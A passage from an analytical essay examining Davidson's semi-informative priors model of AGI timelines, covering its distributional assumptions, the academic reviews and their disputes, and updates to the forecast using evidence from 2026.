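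With 100 parts, the model implies even more progress by 2020. Researchers had probably finished about 98 of the parts, and there was roughly a 60% chance that only one or two remained. This conclusion follows from the 25% chance of AGI within a century, not from examining AI research. For that chance to hold, each part must be easy enough that most would be finished after 64 years. Davidson describes the model as agnostic about progress, and it doesn't directly judge how far the field has come. But its forecast of 6.9% is reasonable only if AGI might have been that close.

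The forecast falls sharply if the forecaster knows that several parts remain. Davidson shows this in an appendix. He gives each part Laplace's very generous first-trial probability of 1/2 and assumes that 64 years of work have finished none of the remaining parts. Each remaining part then has a 16/81 (19.8%) chance of being finished by 2036.

| Parts known to remain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
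| AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

With three parts, the probability of finishing all of them is 0.198 × 0.198 × 0.198, or about 0.8%, well below the 4.2% in his central calculation for calendar years. The forecasts for 2120 fall more slowly as parts are added, because there is more time in a century to finish several hard parts.

More cautious inputs make the result even lower. If AGI always had three parts, a 25% chance of AGI within a century requires a first-trial probability of about 1/60 for each part. If all three parts remain unsolved after 64 years, the chance of AGI by 2036 is (16/139)³, or 0.15%. If researchers have only been working on them for five years, the chance is 0.8%.

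Davidson leaves these figures out of his forecast because they require a judgement about the state of AI research, which his thought experiment excludes. That is consistent, but his reply to the objection then works only for someone who doesn't know what remains to be done. A critic who thinks several separate problems remained in 2020 has a good reason for a forecast below 1%, and neither the models with parts nor the model with steps gives a reason to raise it.

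### How strong the independence assumption is

The critic's figure, however, assumes that the parts are independent, so that finishing one gives no information about how hard the others are. If AGI had 1,000 parts and researchers had finished 997, the forecaster would still judge the last three only by their own long record of failure. Most people would take the 997 successes as a sign that the rest were manageable. Davidson uses this example to show how aggressive the assumption is, and calls it fairly unrealistic. He adds that a model with parts is better than the simple one if AGI has even two roughly independent parts.

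Dropping the assumption can move the forecast either way. The following calculation, which isn't Davidson's, treats all the parts as equally hard, so they share one unknown yearly chance of being finished, with Laplace's uniform prior. If AGI has only three parts and researchers have worked on all three for 64 years without finishing any, the chance of finishing them by 2036 falls from 0.8% to 0.2%, because the failures on each part are now evidence that the other two are hard as well. If AGI has ten parts and researchers finished seven of them after an average of 32 years, the chance of finishing the other three by 2036 rises from 0.8% to 2.3%.

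A single breakthrough might also complete all three parts, in which case they count as one part and the forecast returns to 20%. So anyone using the low figures has to explain both how many parts remain and why solving one wouldn't help with the others.

### Trials as a device

Davidson's third reply is that the trials don't have to be real. An update rule implies a probability for each possible date of AGI, as judged before research began, and he suggests treating this distribution as the actual claim. With one virtual success, the probability that AGI first arrives in trial n is

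(N − 1) / [(N + n − 2) × (N + n − 1)]

If the first-trial probability is 1/300, the probability assigned at the outset to AGI arriving in a given year starts at 1/300 and falls to about a quarter of that by the 299th year, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. This is called a beta-geometric distribution. A forecaster can consider it a sensible way to spread probability over total years, research effort or computation without believing that AI research is literally a series of random trials.

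This avoids the objection but removes the original reason for using this family of distributions, which was the assumption of a constant chance. Davidson concedes that without that assumption the choice is "unmotivated", so he has to show that the distribution behaves sensibly, or that a different one would give much the same answer.

### How it compares with other distributions

The framework includes two familiar distributions as special or limiting cases.

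Fallenstein and Mennen used the Pareto distribution for AGI. Under this distribution, if a year without AGI gives even odds of success within another year, then 30 years without it give even odds within another 30. Davidson considers this unreasonable near the start, because it leaves out any initial doubt. His central rule gives a 0.3% chance of success in the second year after failure in the first, and an 8.4% chance within 30 years after 30 years of failure. After 3,000 years of failure, it gives a 48% chance within another 3,000, nearly the same as the Pareto distribution, because the failures by then far outweigh the initial doubt.

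The other is the geometric distribution, which applies when the chance of success is known exactly. The framework approaches it as the number of virtual successes grows without limit. The forecaster then learns nothing from failure, so someone who began with a 1/300 chance per year would still give 1/300 for the next year after 10,000 years of failure. Under Davidson's central rule, the chance would have fallen to 1/10,300.

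A uniform distribution, as judged at the start, gives every year until some final date the same probability of being the year AGI arrives. The framework can't reproduce this, because its probabilities always decline from one year to the next. Davidson would use a uniform distribution only when there is a date by which AGI should have arrived. Without one, the choice of final date is arbitrary, which makes the probability for each year arbitrary too.

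He rejects the normal distribution, or bell curve, because it makes success look more likely the longer the project overruns. Suppose the wait for AGI has a mean of 100 years and a standard deviation of 50. The chance of success in the next year is then about 1.6% after 100 years of failure, 8.1% after 300 and 15% after 500. Being four centuries late should not make success seem more likely. But the yearly chance can reasonably rise for part of a project's history, as it did with the light bulb and does in the models with several parts, and the simple framework can't represent this.

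### The long tail

The framework also assigns a lot of probability to a very long wait. The table shows the chance that AGI still doesn't exist after a given number of years, as judged in 1956 with a calendar-year first-trial probability of 1/300. In the last two columns, a trial is a 1% rise in total research effort, and the number of researchers grows until 2100 and then stays constant.

| Years of effort | Calendar years, v = 1 | Calendar years, v = 0.5 | Research effort, 4.3% growth | Research effort, 12.9% growth |
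|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 67% | 71% | 67% | 40% |
| 1,200 | 20% | 33% | 56% | 34% |
| 40,000 | 0.7% | 6% | 48% | 30% |
| 1.2 million | 0.02% | 1.1% | 41% | 28% |

(For one virtual success, Davidson prints 0.002% in the last row. This and the three figures before it in his table are ten times too small by his own formula.)

With one virtual success or fewer, the average wait for AGI is infinite, because the chance that it takes longer than n years shrinks so slowly as n grows that very long waits dominate the average. The median wait with one virtual success is only 299 years. An infinite average is odd in a forecast of a real project, but it has little effect on the probability of AGI by 2036.

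A long tail is useful to someone who thinks AGI may be extraordinarily hard, but the framework doesn't let that person choose the tail freely. Fewer virtual successes make the yearly probability fall faster at first and more slowly later. A forecaster who wants it to fall slowly throughout has to accept a different first-trial probability, because the yearly probabilities must add up to one.

### When there is a date by which success is likely

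The long tail is a problem when the forecaster is confident that AGI will arrive by a certain point. In Davidson's example, a forecaster is sure that AGI needs more than 10^20 operations and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40. Each tenfold increase in computation is a trial, so there are 20 trials between the two limits, with one virtual success.

If the chance of AGI within 20 trials is 90%, then 20/(N − 1 + 20) = 0.9, so N − 1 is about 2.2. The chance of AGI within the first three tenfold increases is then 3/(2.2 + 3), or 57%, and within the first nine it is 80%. The forecaster meant to claim only that AGI will probably need less than 10^40 operations, but the framework implies that it will probably need less than 10^23.

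Greater confidence in the upper limit makes this worse. If the forecaster is 95% sure of it, the chance of AGI is 49% within the first tenfold increase and 74% within the first three. (Davidson puts these at over 50% and over 75%, slightly more than his formula gives.) The distribution's tail declines so slowly that leaving only 5% beyond 10^40 requires putting most of the rest near the beginning.

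For comparison, a log-uniform distribution that spreads 90% probability equally over the 20 tenfold increases gives a 13.5% chance within the first three and about 40% within nine. This is why he used one for the computation that evolution needed. He recommends the semi-informative framework only when the evidence doesn't suggest a particular date or a latest possible date. It would be a poor way to forecast the next British election, which has a legal deadline, or when a project will finish if many similar projects have taken about the same time.

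### Would another distribution change the answer?

Davidson expects that any other reasonable distribution would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two. He argues that the forecast depends mainly on how hard AGI seemed at the start, how much failure should lower the estimate, and how fast research and computation will grow. If these stay the same, a different distribution should give a similar probability of AGI arriving between 2020 and 2036. The main exception he can think of is a distribution that singles out those years, which he thinks nobody in 1956 could have justified. He calls the argument inconclusive and says he spent little time looking outside his own framework.

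The claim is well supported when the chance of AGI within a century stays at 25%. Spreading that 25% evenly over the hundred years gives a forecast of 4.8% for 2036. If each year's probability instead rises in proportion to the time since 1956, the forecast is 6.4%. Both forecasts, and the 6.9% from 100 parts, are within a factor of two of the simple model's 4.2%.

Davidson's claim that a slower decline would make little difference holds up less well when the first-trial probability is the fixed quantity. He compares his distribution with a flat one, which gives every year the same probability as the first. For a first-trial probability of 1/100, he gives forecasts of 8.9% from his own distribution and 16% from the flat one. But 16% is the flat distribution's probability for the sixteen years from 2020 as judged in 1956. By 2020, the years assigned 64 of its 100 percentage points have passed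 without AGI, so the forecast should be 16/36, or 44%, five times his own. He could fairly call this flat distribution overconfident, since it gives AGI an 80% chance within 80 years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the corrected figure is 6.8%, and his claim holds.

Davidson mentions that the forecast can also fall by much more than half if AGI has many parts and the forecaster fixes the chance of AGI over 500 years instead of 100. With 100 parts and the same 500-year chance as the simple model, the forecast falls from 4.2% to 2.9% for a first-trial probability of 1/300. For 1/1000, it falls from 1.5% to about 0.1%, because AGI then has only a 0.5% chance of arriving within the first century.

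He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident in such a slow start, and he accounts for that view only through the probability he assigns to AGI being impossible.

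## The academic reviews and the dispute over precise probabilities

Open Philanthropy commissioned three outside reviews of Davidson's report and published them alongside it, each followed by his response. The reviewers were the economist Robin Hanson, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, and the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who wrote their review together. The draft they read put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 7%, with a range of 1% to 17%. The reviewers questioned the constant chance per trial and proposed other reference classes. They also asked whether the report should produce a single probability at all.

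### Hanson on scattered assumptions

Hanson (2020) begins *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* by discussing presentation. He writes that the abstract and introduction of an ideal mathematical paper make the assumptions and conclusions clear, so a reader who trusts the author to avoid errors can stop there. In other papers, the key assumptions are scattered through the text and readers have to search for them.

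The published report opens with a summary that defines the four inputs and lists the main settings for the low, central and high cases. In the summary, 15% of the central case uses a start date of 2000, but Davidson explains only in an appendix that this 15% is the evolutionary anchor, which supplies 2.8 of the 7.4 percentage points in the recalculated central forecast. Hanson's complaint still applies, because someone who read only the summary wouldn't know that more than a third of the estimate comes from a biological comparison.

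### Hanson on early dates

Hanson also worries that the framework abstracts too much from important details. If the true distribution of arrival dates is "some generic lump", which starts low, rises to a peak and then falls, it differs most from Davidson's in the early years, because Davidson's is highest at the start and declines from there. Hanson would be more comfortable using such a simple model to estimate the median date than the low percentiles, but low percentiles are the report's main output.

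He is right about where the forecast falls. As judged in 1956, the central case gives AGI about a 24% chance of arriving by 2020 and a 30% chance by 2036, and the forecast depends entirely on that difference of six percentage points.

Davidson lists eleven distributions that someone might explore, and he expects other reasonable distributions to change the result by less than a factor of two. One of the eleven, the Lomax distribution, is what his own rule becomes as trials get shorter. Another, the log-normal, is a bell curve when the waiting time is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and it is a good stand-in for Hanson's lump.

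The table compares the forecasts for 2036 from Davidson's calendar-year rule and from two log-normal distributions. Neither Hanson nor Davidson made this calculation. About two-thirds of the wide distribution lies within a factor of 2.7 of its median, and about two-thirds of the narrow one lies within a factor of 1.6.

| Distribution | With a median wait of 299 years | With a 25% chance within 100 years |
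|---|---|---|
| Davidson's rule, starting at 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Wide lump | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| Narrow lump | 0.3% | 7.7% |

If the forecaster knows the median, Hanson's worry is justified, because the narrow lump gives a forecast less than a tenth of Davidson's. But Davidson chose 1/300 largely because it gives AGI a 25% chance within a century of effort, and that century ends in 2056, only twenty years after the forecast date. If that 25% is held fixed instead, both lumps give higher forecasts than his rule, but less than twice as high.

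This defence works only if Davidson can estimate a low percentile directly. His evidence for the 25% is a list of past successes and a rough correction for the failures missing from it, so Hanson could reasonably say that the defence just moves the guesswork to estimating that percentile.

### Halpern's two coins

Halpern found the report's question completely clear and called the work the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He thought Davidson's single estimate was probably as reasonable as any other, but he objected to the goal of producing one.

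His example is a pair of coins, one known to be fair and the other with a completely unknown bias. By symmetry, the chance of heads on the next toss is 1/2 for both, although we know much more about the first.

A set of probabilities can show the difference. The fair coin's set contains only 0.5, while the other coin's might contain 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If a ticket pays $1 on heads, it is worth 50 cents on average with the fair coin, and 10, 50 or 90 cents with the other, depending on which probability is right. Someone who averages the three values will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket on either coin, but someone who considers only the worst case will pay at most 10 cents for a ticket on the second.

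A buyer this cautious can miss a guaranteed profit. If someone offers the buyer a heads ticket and a tails ticket on the second coin, one at a time and for 40 cents each, the buyer refuses both. Together the tickets would have cost 80 cents and paid $1 whichever way the coin landed.

Davidson's framework does distinguish between the coins in how their estimates respond to evidence. Ten heads in a row leave the estimate for the fair coin at 1/2, but under Laplace's rule they raise the estimate for the unknown coin to 11/12. The number of virtual successes controls how much the estimate changes within a rule, and the hyperprior adds to the change by shifting weight between rules. The calculation therefore includes information about confidence as failures accumulate, and Davidson discards it only at the end, by averaging everything into one figure.

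Halpern accepts most of this. He would also put weights on several probability distributions and update the weights on the evidence, much as the hyperprior does. But he objects to the averaging. He thinks the probability of AGI by 2036 isn't very interesting in itself, because people want it to make decisions, and the report doesn't discuss how to make them.

### Deciding without an average

Someone with a single probability would normally choose the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average result. Halpern prefers a rule that he and S. Leung published in 2015, called minimax weighted expected regret. Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best available one would have done. For each probability distribution in the set, the rule works out the average regret from an action and multiplies it by that distribution's weight. The decision-maker then picks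 the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest. (This rule isn't as cautious as the buyer above. With equal weights on the three probabilities, it would pay up to 50 cents for either ticket.)

In his response, Davidson worked through an invented example about funding AI safety research:

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Four of five equally weighted forecasts put AGI far away, and the fifth puts it near. Investing has an expected utility of 3/5 and not investing has 1, so expected utility favours keeping the money. But the largest regret from investing is 1, while the largest regret from not investing is 2, under the fifth forecast, so Halpern's rule favours investing.

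This example exaggerates the disagreement because all its forecasts are certain. A fairer test is to apply both rules to Davidson's low, central and high cases, which give AGI a 1.3%, 7.4% and 18% chance by 2036. Suppose all three had equal weight in 1956. By 2020, relative to a weight of 1 for the low case, the central case has fallen to about 0.80 and the high case to about 0.72. Suppose also that some preparation is useful only if AGI arrives by 2036. Under expected utility, the preparation is worth buying if the loss it would prevent in that case is more than about 12 times its cost. Under Halpern's rule, the threshold is about 9 times.

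The choice of rule matters only for decisions that are already fairly close. Halpern notes that the two rules converge as the decision-maker becomes surer which probability is right. That would take a long time for AGI. If AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2036, the high case would still have about 60% of the low case's weight.

Davidson conceded that averaging suits someone who maximises expected utility but not someone who uses certain other decision rules. He left those rules out because he wanted to start with the simplest analysis, and because comparing rules would have required a list of possible actions and their payoffs for different arrival dates. The second reason is a good one, since people would use the forecast for many different decisions. It also means that a reader who shares Halpern's view can't rely on the 8% alone and has to use the separate cases and their weights, which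 Davidson publishes.

### Factors that nobody listed

Halpern was willing to bet that Davidson had missed some relevant factors. He suspected that Davidson had found more of them the longer he thought about the problem, and that ten smart people would find others. For example, a government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another that seemed close to AGI. AGI might also need three breakthroughs in sequence, in which case the inputs would have to be recalculated after each one. Davidson thought such sequences matter little to the result, but Halpern disagreed.

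Davidson agreed that the report probably leaves out some unknown considerations, and said readers should treat it as one perspective on when AGI will arrive, not a comprehensive analysis. He could have added in his defense that forecasting from past projects already allows for some surprises, because those projects also faced wars, hostile governments and lost funding. But it can't allow for dangers peculiar to AGI, such as an attack meant to stop a rival from developing it first.

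Halpern also made some smaller requests:

- He wanted a comparison with other attempts to forecast rare events, including economists' work on breakthroughs and the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe.
- He took the record of mathematical conjectures more seriously than Davidson did, as evidence about breakthroughs in general. Using it alone would raise the calendar-year forecast from about 4% to 6%.
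- He pointed out that if the number of AI researchers kept growing at a constant rate, it would eventually exceed the number of people. At 11% a year from 22,400 researchers, that would happen in the 2140s, too late to affect a forecast for 2036.
- He asked what it meant for a set of distributions to be "adequate". Davidson explained that he meant a different set wouldn't change the results by more than a factor of two, and edited the passage.

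### Whether a range removes the false precision

In the draft, Davidson's final probability was 7.3%. Hájek and Strasser thought it summed up his conclusion nicely, but objected that its precision ("including a decimal place!") didn't fit a vague question, imprecise inputs and many subjective choices. They wanted a wider range. They added that one might go further and insist on an imprecise probability, which is different from a range.

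The published summary drops the decimal place and gives the probability as "about 8%", but the range hardly changed, going from 1–17% to 1–18%. Davidson regards 1/3000 and 1/50 as the outer limits of a defensible first-trial probability. Using those limits in his low and high cases, instead of 1/1000 and 1/100, gives a range of about 0.5% to 20%. So by his own standards, the top of the published range is about right, but the bottom could be less than half as high.

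Davidson's range describes disagreement between people. One reasonable person might say 3% and another 15%, but each would have a single number they could bet on. Hájek and Strasser had in mind a view they associate with the philosopher James Joyce, which holds that nobody should have a precise probability when the evidence is this poor, and that one person's belief is instead the whole set of numbers.

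A choice between two bets shows how a precise probability differs from a range. The first bet pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2036. The second pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. Someone whose probability of AGI by 2036 is exactly 8% finds the bets equally attractive when eight balls are red and prefers the urn when nine are. Someone whose belief is the whole range from 1% to 18% has no settled preference with eight or nine red balls, and clearly prefers the urn only when more than 18 are red.

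No range of precise opinions, however wide, can satisfy someone who holds this view. But imprecise probabilities also require precise choices, because the set needs limits. If the evidence can't justify 8% over 9%, it is hard to see how it justifies a limit of 18% over 17% or 20%. Halpern's weights make the limits less important, since an extreme forecast can stay in the set with little weight, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

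A forecaster also cannot avoid the problem by refusing to choose a first-trial probability. Suppose someone allows every value between 0 and 1, counts calendar years from 1956 as trials and uses one virtual success. In 1956, their chance of AGI within sixteen years ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%. After 64 years without AGI, the range for the next sixteen years is 0% to 20%. The failures lower the upper end of the range, but the lower end stays near zero however many there are. Only the reference classes keep the forecast away from zero, so a person who finds them too vague to use has no reason within the framework to call 1% too low.

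### The quarrel over what the reviews amount to

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky cited the reviews as part of his case that this could be the most important century in history. He acknowledged that some reviewers had significant disagreements with Open Philanthropy's reports on AI, but wrote that none of these seemed to show a report contradicting a clear consensus of experts or literature. He believed the hypothesis more strongly after this process.

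This test is easy to pass. Karnofsky himself says that no field of experts studies when transformative AI will arrive, so the report had no expert consensus on the date to contradict. Philosophers also disagree about whether beliefs should take the form of precise probabilities. A reviewer could have rejected Davidson's whole approach and still agreed that the report passed.

The argument peaked in 2022, when the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered $500,000 for analysis that substantially changed its views on AI. An entry could win by moving the fund's 20% probability of AGI by 2043 down to 10% or up to 45%. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, had earlier prompted Davidson's investigation at Open Philanthropy.

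The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist replied that experts would be more likely to enter if they knew why earlier criticism hadn't changed anyone's mind. Nostalgebraist judged all three reviews of the semi-informative priors report to be strongly negative, in the sense that someone who agreed with any of them wouldn't use the report's reasoning to guide decisions in the way Karnofsky and Beckstead recommended.

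Davidson answered that the quotations from Halpern and from Hájek and Strasser didn't support this, because the reviewers were criticising the precision of the numbers and the use of a single probability measure, not saying that the estimate was too high or too low. He quoted Halpern's praise for the seriousness of the attempt and pointed out that he had already published a response to each review.

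Nostalgebraist and Davidson both quoted Halpern selectively. Nostalgebraist left out the praise, and Davidson left out the next sentence, in which Halpern says he wouldn't bet on the conclusions. Davidson is right that neither Halpern's review nor Hájek and Strasser's called for a higher or lower estimate. Halpern accepted the number as a single estimate, and Hájek and Strasser asked for a wider range without saying that its centre should move.

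But nostalgebraist's claim was about decisions, and it fits Halpern's view of those fairly well, since Halpern rejected choosing an action based on a single probability. Accepting his view doesn't imply worrying less about AGI, because in both calculations above his rule recommends preparing in cases where maximizing expected utility doesn't.

Hanson's review is the best evidence for nostalgebraist's side, and Davidson did not defend the report against it in his answer. Hanson doubted the low percentiles themselves, and a wider range or a different decision rule wouldn't remove that doubt.

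How much this matters depends on how the report is used. Karnofsky lists the report under the burden of proof, separately from the surveys and biological anchors that he uses for probability estimates. He concludes from it that AI research has a short history and fast-growing investment, so nobody should be too surprised if transformative AI comes soon. That conclusion doesn't require a precise probability of 8%, and the objections of Halpern and of Hájek and Strasser don't undermine it. It does require a non-negligible chance of early arrival, which is the part of the distribution that Hanson trusted least.

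## The evidence left out and how to add it back

Davidson offered 8% as a starting point, not as his overall view of when AGI will arrive. He expected people to add the evidence his thought experiment excludes, such as what AI systems can do and what experts expect. He suggests that someone who starts at 5% can ask whether the rest of what they know supports a higher probability, a lower one, or neither clearly. In 2021 he thought this other evidence supported a lower probability of AGI in the next few years, but as of late 2026 it supports a higher one, probably much higher.

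### When a prior is worth having

Davidson distinguishes between projects the framework applies to and projects it is useful for. It applies when a forecaster is deeply uncertain how hard something is and the admissible evidence doesn't suggest a particular date or a deadline. This includes many non-technological events. He thinks someone could in principle use it to forecast a socialist revolution in the United States, or the year the country stops being the strongest power.

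The framework isn't useful if the evidence it excludes is much better than the evidence it uses. For example, once Apple has announced when the next iPhone will go on sale, a forecaster doesn't need a prior over release dates.

A more common reason the framework is less useful is that people can measure their progress and how fast they are making it. The number of transistors on a chip has risen at a fairly steady rate, so a forecaster predicting when it will pass some threshold should just extrapolate the trend. Davidson says much the same about American income per person. Visible precursors also make the framework less useful, as in his example of a civilisation on Mars.

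Forecasters now have several candidate measures of progress towards AGI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, extends four trends, including the quality of AI systems' research judgement and the share of research tasks that AI automates at Anthropic. Extending the trends gives dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

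None of these is as good a measure as the transistor count, for which the forecaster knows both the rate of progress and the threshold. Forecasters can only guess how much research judgement a superhuman researcher would need. The trends are also unsteady. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model implied less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as it now appears to. So by Davidson's tests the prior is less useful than it was in 2021, but the alternatives aren't yet good enough to replace it.

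### Ruling out the next few years

Davidson built one correction into the framework. In 2021, many people thought AGI was impossible within five years because the best systems were so far from it. The isolated forecaster can't use that reasoning, but anyone who accepts the conclusion can count the years to 2025 as failures in advance, which lowers Davidson's central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. People who would rule out AGI for longer can enter a later year in his online tool.

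By the end of 2026, these years are actual failures. With a calendar-year first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, there are now 70 failed trials and ten remaining, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is

10 / (299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379 ≈ 2.6%

This calculation isn't Davidson's, and it assumes that nobody builds AGI in the last weeks of 2026. Compared with his 4.2% for 2020, the numerator has fallen from 16 to 10. The denominator is the same because each year that passes moves one trial from the future to the past.

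Nearly all of the fall comes from having less time left. With ten years to go and only the original 64 failures, the chance would be 2.7%, so the six extra failures make almost no difference. The chance of AGI within the *next sixteen years* is still 4.2%, or 16/385.

Davidson's central estimate falls somewhat more than the loss of five years out of sixteen would suggest. If research and computation grew steadily, the recalculated central case would fall from 7.4% to about 5.0%. His figure is lower, perhaps because he assumed that spending on computation would grow fastest in the early years.

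Correcting for the fact that AGI hasn't arrived yet can only lower the forecast for a fixed date such as 2036, under any distribution. The framework has no matching correction for learning that AI systems have become much more capable, except that growth in research and computation adds trials. Someone who counted calendar years and changed nothing else would have cut their estimate for 2036 by more than a third between 2020 and 2026, however much AI systems improved in those years.

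### What the excluded evidence suggested in 2021

In an appendix, Davidson sketched how other evidence might change the prior. He noted that AI systems already outperformed humans in many narrow areas but were far from matching them at parenting, running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. Progress was fast, but he didn't think it was fast enough to close the gap in a few years. This was a reason to put the chance of AGI in the near future below the prior.

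How far below, and for how many years, depended on the size of the gap, the speed and steadiness of progress, and the forecaster's confidence in judging them.

For later decades, most of his other evidence supported higher probabilities than his framework gave. This evidence included surveys of experts and, to a slight extent, Cotra's draft report on the computation needed for transformative AI. Economic history was ambiguous. American income per person had grown at a remarkably steady rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt that anything like AGI will soon speed up growth. But several models fitted to the much longer history of the world economy predict faster growth this century.

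### What it suggests in 2026

Of the four abilities Davidson listed, new evidence about scientific research matters most for AGI, because AI that improves AI could bring it sooner. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

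AI still seems to struggle with running a business. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, contrasts this with a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and gives four reasons why AGI may still be a long way off. Davidson's definition of AGI requires the ability to do virtually every cognitive task, so success in mathematics and programming isn't enough.

Expert forecasts vary widely. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported when a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) expected most of the panel to agree that AGI exists. The experts' median was 2050. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, but allows it to cost up to five times as much as a person, according to *AGI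 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts. This definition is looser than Davidson's about both how much work AI must be able to do and how much it may cost.

Patel (2026) recorded two more opinions in November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Ege Erdil, who helped devise the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, expects full automation later than Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project does, but even his median is 2040.

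| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's central case, 2021 | AGI | 8% by 2036, 11% by 2050 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, by the panel's definition | Median of 2050 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
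| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

Even the panel, the most cautious of the 2026 forecasters in the table, is far above the prior. If its median means even odds of AGI by 2050, it gives AGI between four and five times the chance that Davidson's central case did, though part of the gap may come from its looser definition. The panel also answered months before METR's estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) surveys reactions to METR's work in *Quickly, There's No Time* and reports large moves towards earlier dates, though he acknowledges that many sceptics remain.

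There is some reason to shift the panel's date earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. But forecasters who underestimated those eighteen months may not have put AGI too late, because the last few abilities could take far longer than the trend suggests.

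Expert opinion also swings a lot. The forecasting company FutureSearch found that most of the forecasters it tracks moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and that everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Wiblin was preparing an explanation of why timelines were getting longer when they began to shorten. A forecaster who relied on expert opinion alone would have moved their date later and then earlier within about a year.

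Some older forecasts have failed. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Such failures are a reason to start from the record of ambitious projects and adjust the estimate using the evidence, rather than adopt the latest expert median.

### One update with numbers

Adding evidence to the prior requires judging how likely that evidence would be if AGI were coming by 2036 and how likely it would be if AGI weren't. The example below uses invented values for both and starts from Davidson's 4.6%, which is slightly too high by the end of 2026 because one more year has passed.

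The evidence is that AI has substantially sped up AI research by 2026. Suppose that this had a 50% chance of happening if AGI arrives by 2036, since AGI could also come from a later breakthrough with little warning. Suppose it had a 5% chance if AGI doesn't arrive by then, since AI might be very good at programming and experiments but remain poor at other work. The evidence is then ten times as likely in the first case. The odds of AGI by 2036 rise from about 1 to 21 to 10 to 21, which is a probability of

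(0.046 × 0.50) / (0.046 × 0.50 + 0.954 × 0.05) ≈ 33%

The result depends heavily on the 5%. If research could easily speed up without leading to AGI within ten years, that figure should be higher. Raising it to 20% lowers the result to 11%, while reducing it to 1% raises the result to 71%. This one judgement could account for most of the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo, and the semi-informative framework does not help to settle it.

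The starting point also matters. With the original 50% and 5%, someone who starts at 1% reaches only 9%, while starting at the calendar-year figure of 2.6% leads to 21%. If the evidence were a thousand times as likely with AGI on the way as without it, even the person who started at 1% would end up above 90%, and there would be no need to argue about reference classes.

Applying a second factor of ten because experts have moved their dates earlier would count the same evidence twice, since many of them moved because of METR's report. Similarly, a forecaster who has already counted the growth of computation as extra trials can't treat it as wholly new evidence.

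### How much weight Open Philanthropy gave the estimate

Karnofsky used the framework as one of several sources in his 2021 post on AI timelines. He was forecasting transformative AI, and compared his own figures with three sets of estimates:

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI experts | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | Over 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
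| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own view | Over 10% | About 50% | About two-thirds |

In 2022, a team of volunteers published a red-team review of the post, in which they deliberately looked for faults. They concluded that Karnofsky had read the three sources correctly and that his figures were consistent with them. Their main complaint about the numbers was that he hadn't explained how he got from the sources to his forecast, or how much weight he gave each one. They also noted that six of the nine pieces in his summary table came from Open Philanthropy.

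Karnofsky's figure of two-thirds for 2100 suggests that he gave semi-informative priors little weight. The other two sources average 75%, and a weighted average of that and Davidson's 20% comes to two-thirds if Davidson gets about 15% of the weight. Karnofsky didn't say he calculated it this way, but a much larger weight is hard to reconcile with his figure.

A critic in an online discussion of AI forecasts nevertheless suspected that funders had given the report far too much weight. The critic had the impression that Open Philanthropy and other funders expected AGI to take two to three times as long as the typical AI safety researcher did. The critic argued that the framework should have applied to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, as well as to AGI. The critic concluded that funders should discard the framework because it hadn't predicted the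 recent progress towards passing that test.

This objection has some force. Suppose the Turing test had the same inputs as AGI and a system first passed it in 2023. The calendar-year rule would have given only a 0.8% chance of a first pass between 2021 and 2023. But applied from 1956, the rule gave an 18% chance of success by 2023, so a pass by then isn't very surprising. The critic also chose the test after seeing the progress, and a better check would include milestones that AI hadn't reached.

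Discarding the framework would in any case be an overreaction to one success. If the Turing test and AGI belonged to the same series of trials, the success would roughly double the estimated yearly chance, from 1/367 to 2/367. That would be a large change for someone who relied only on the prior, but the forecast would still be far from those of most safety researchers.

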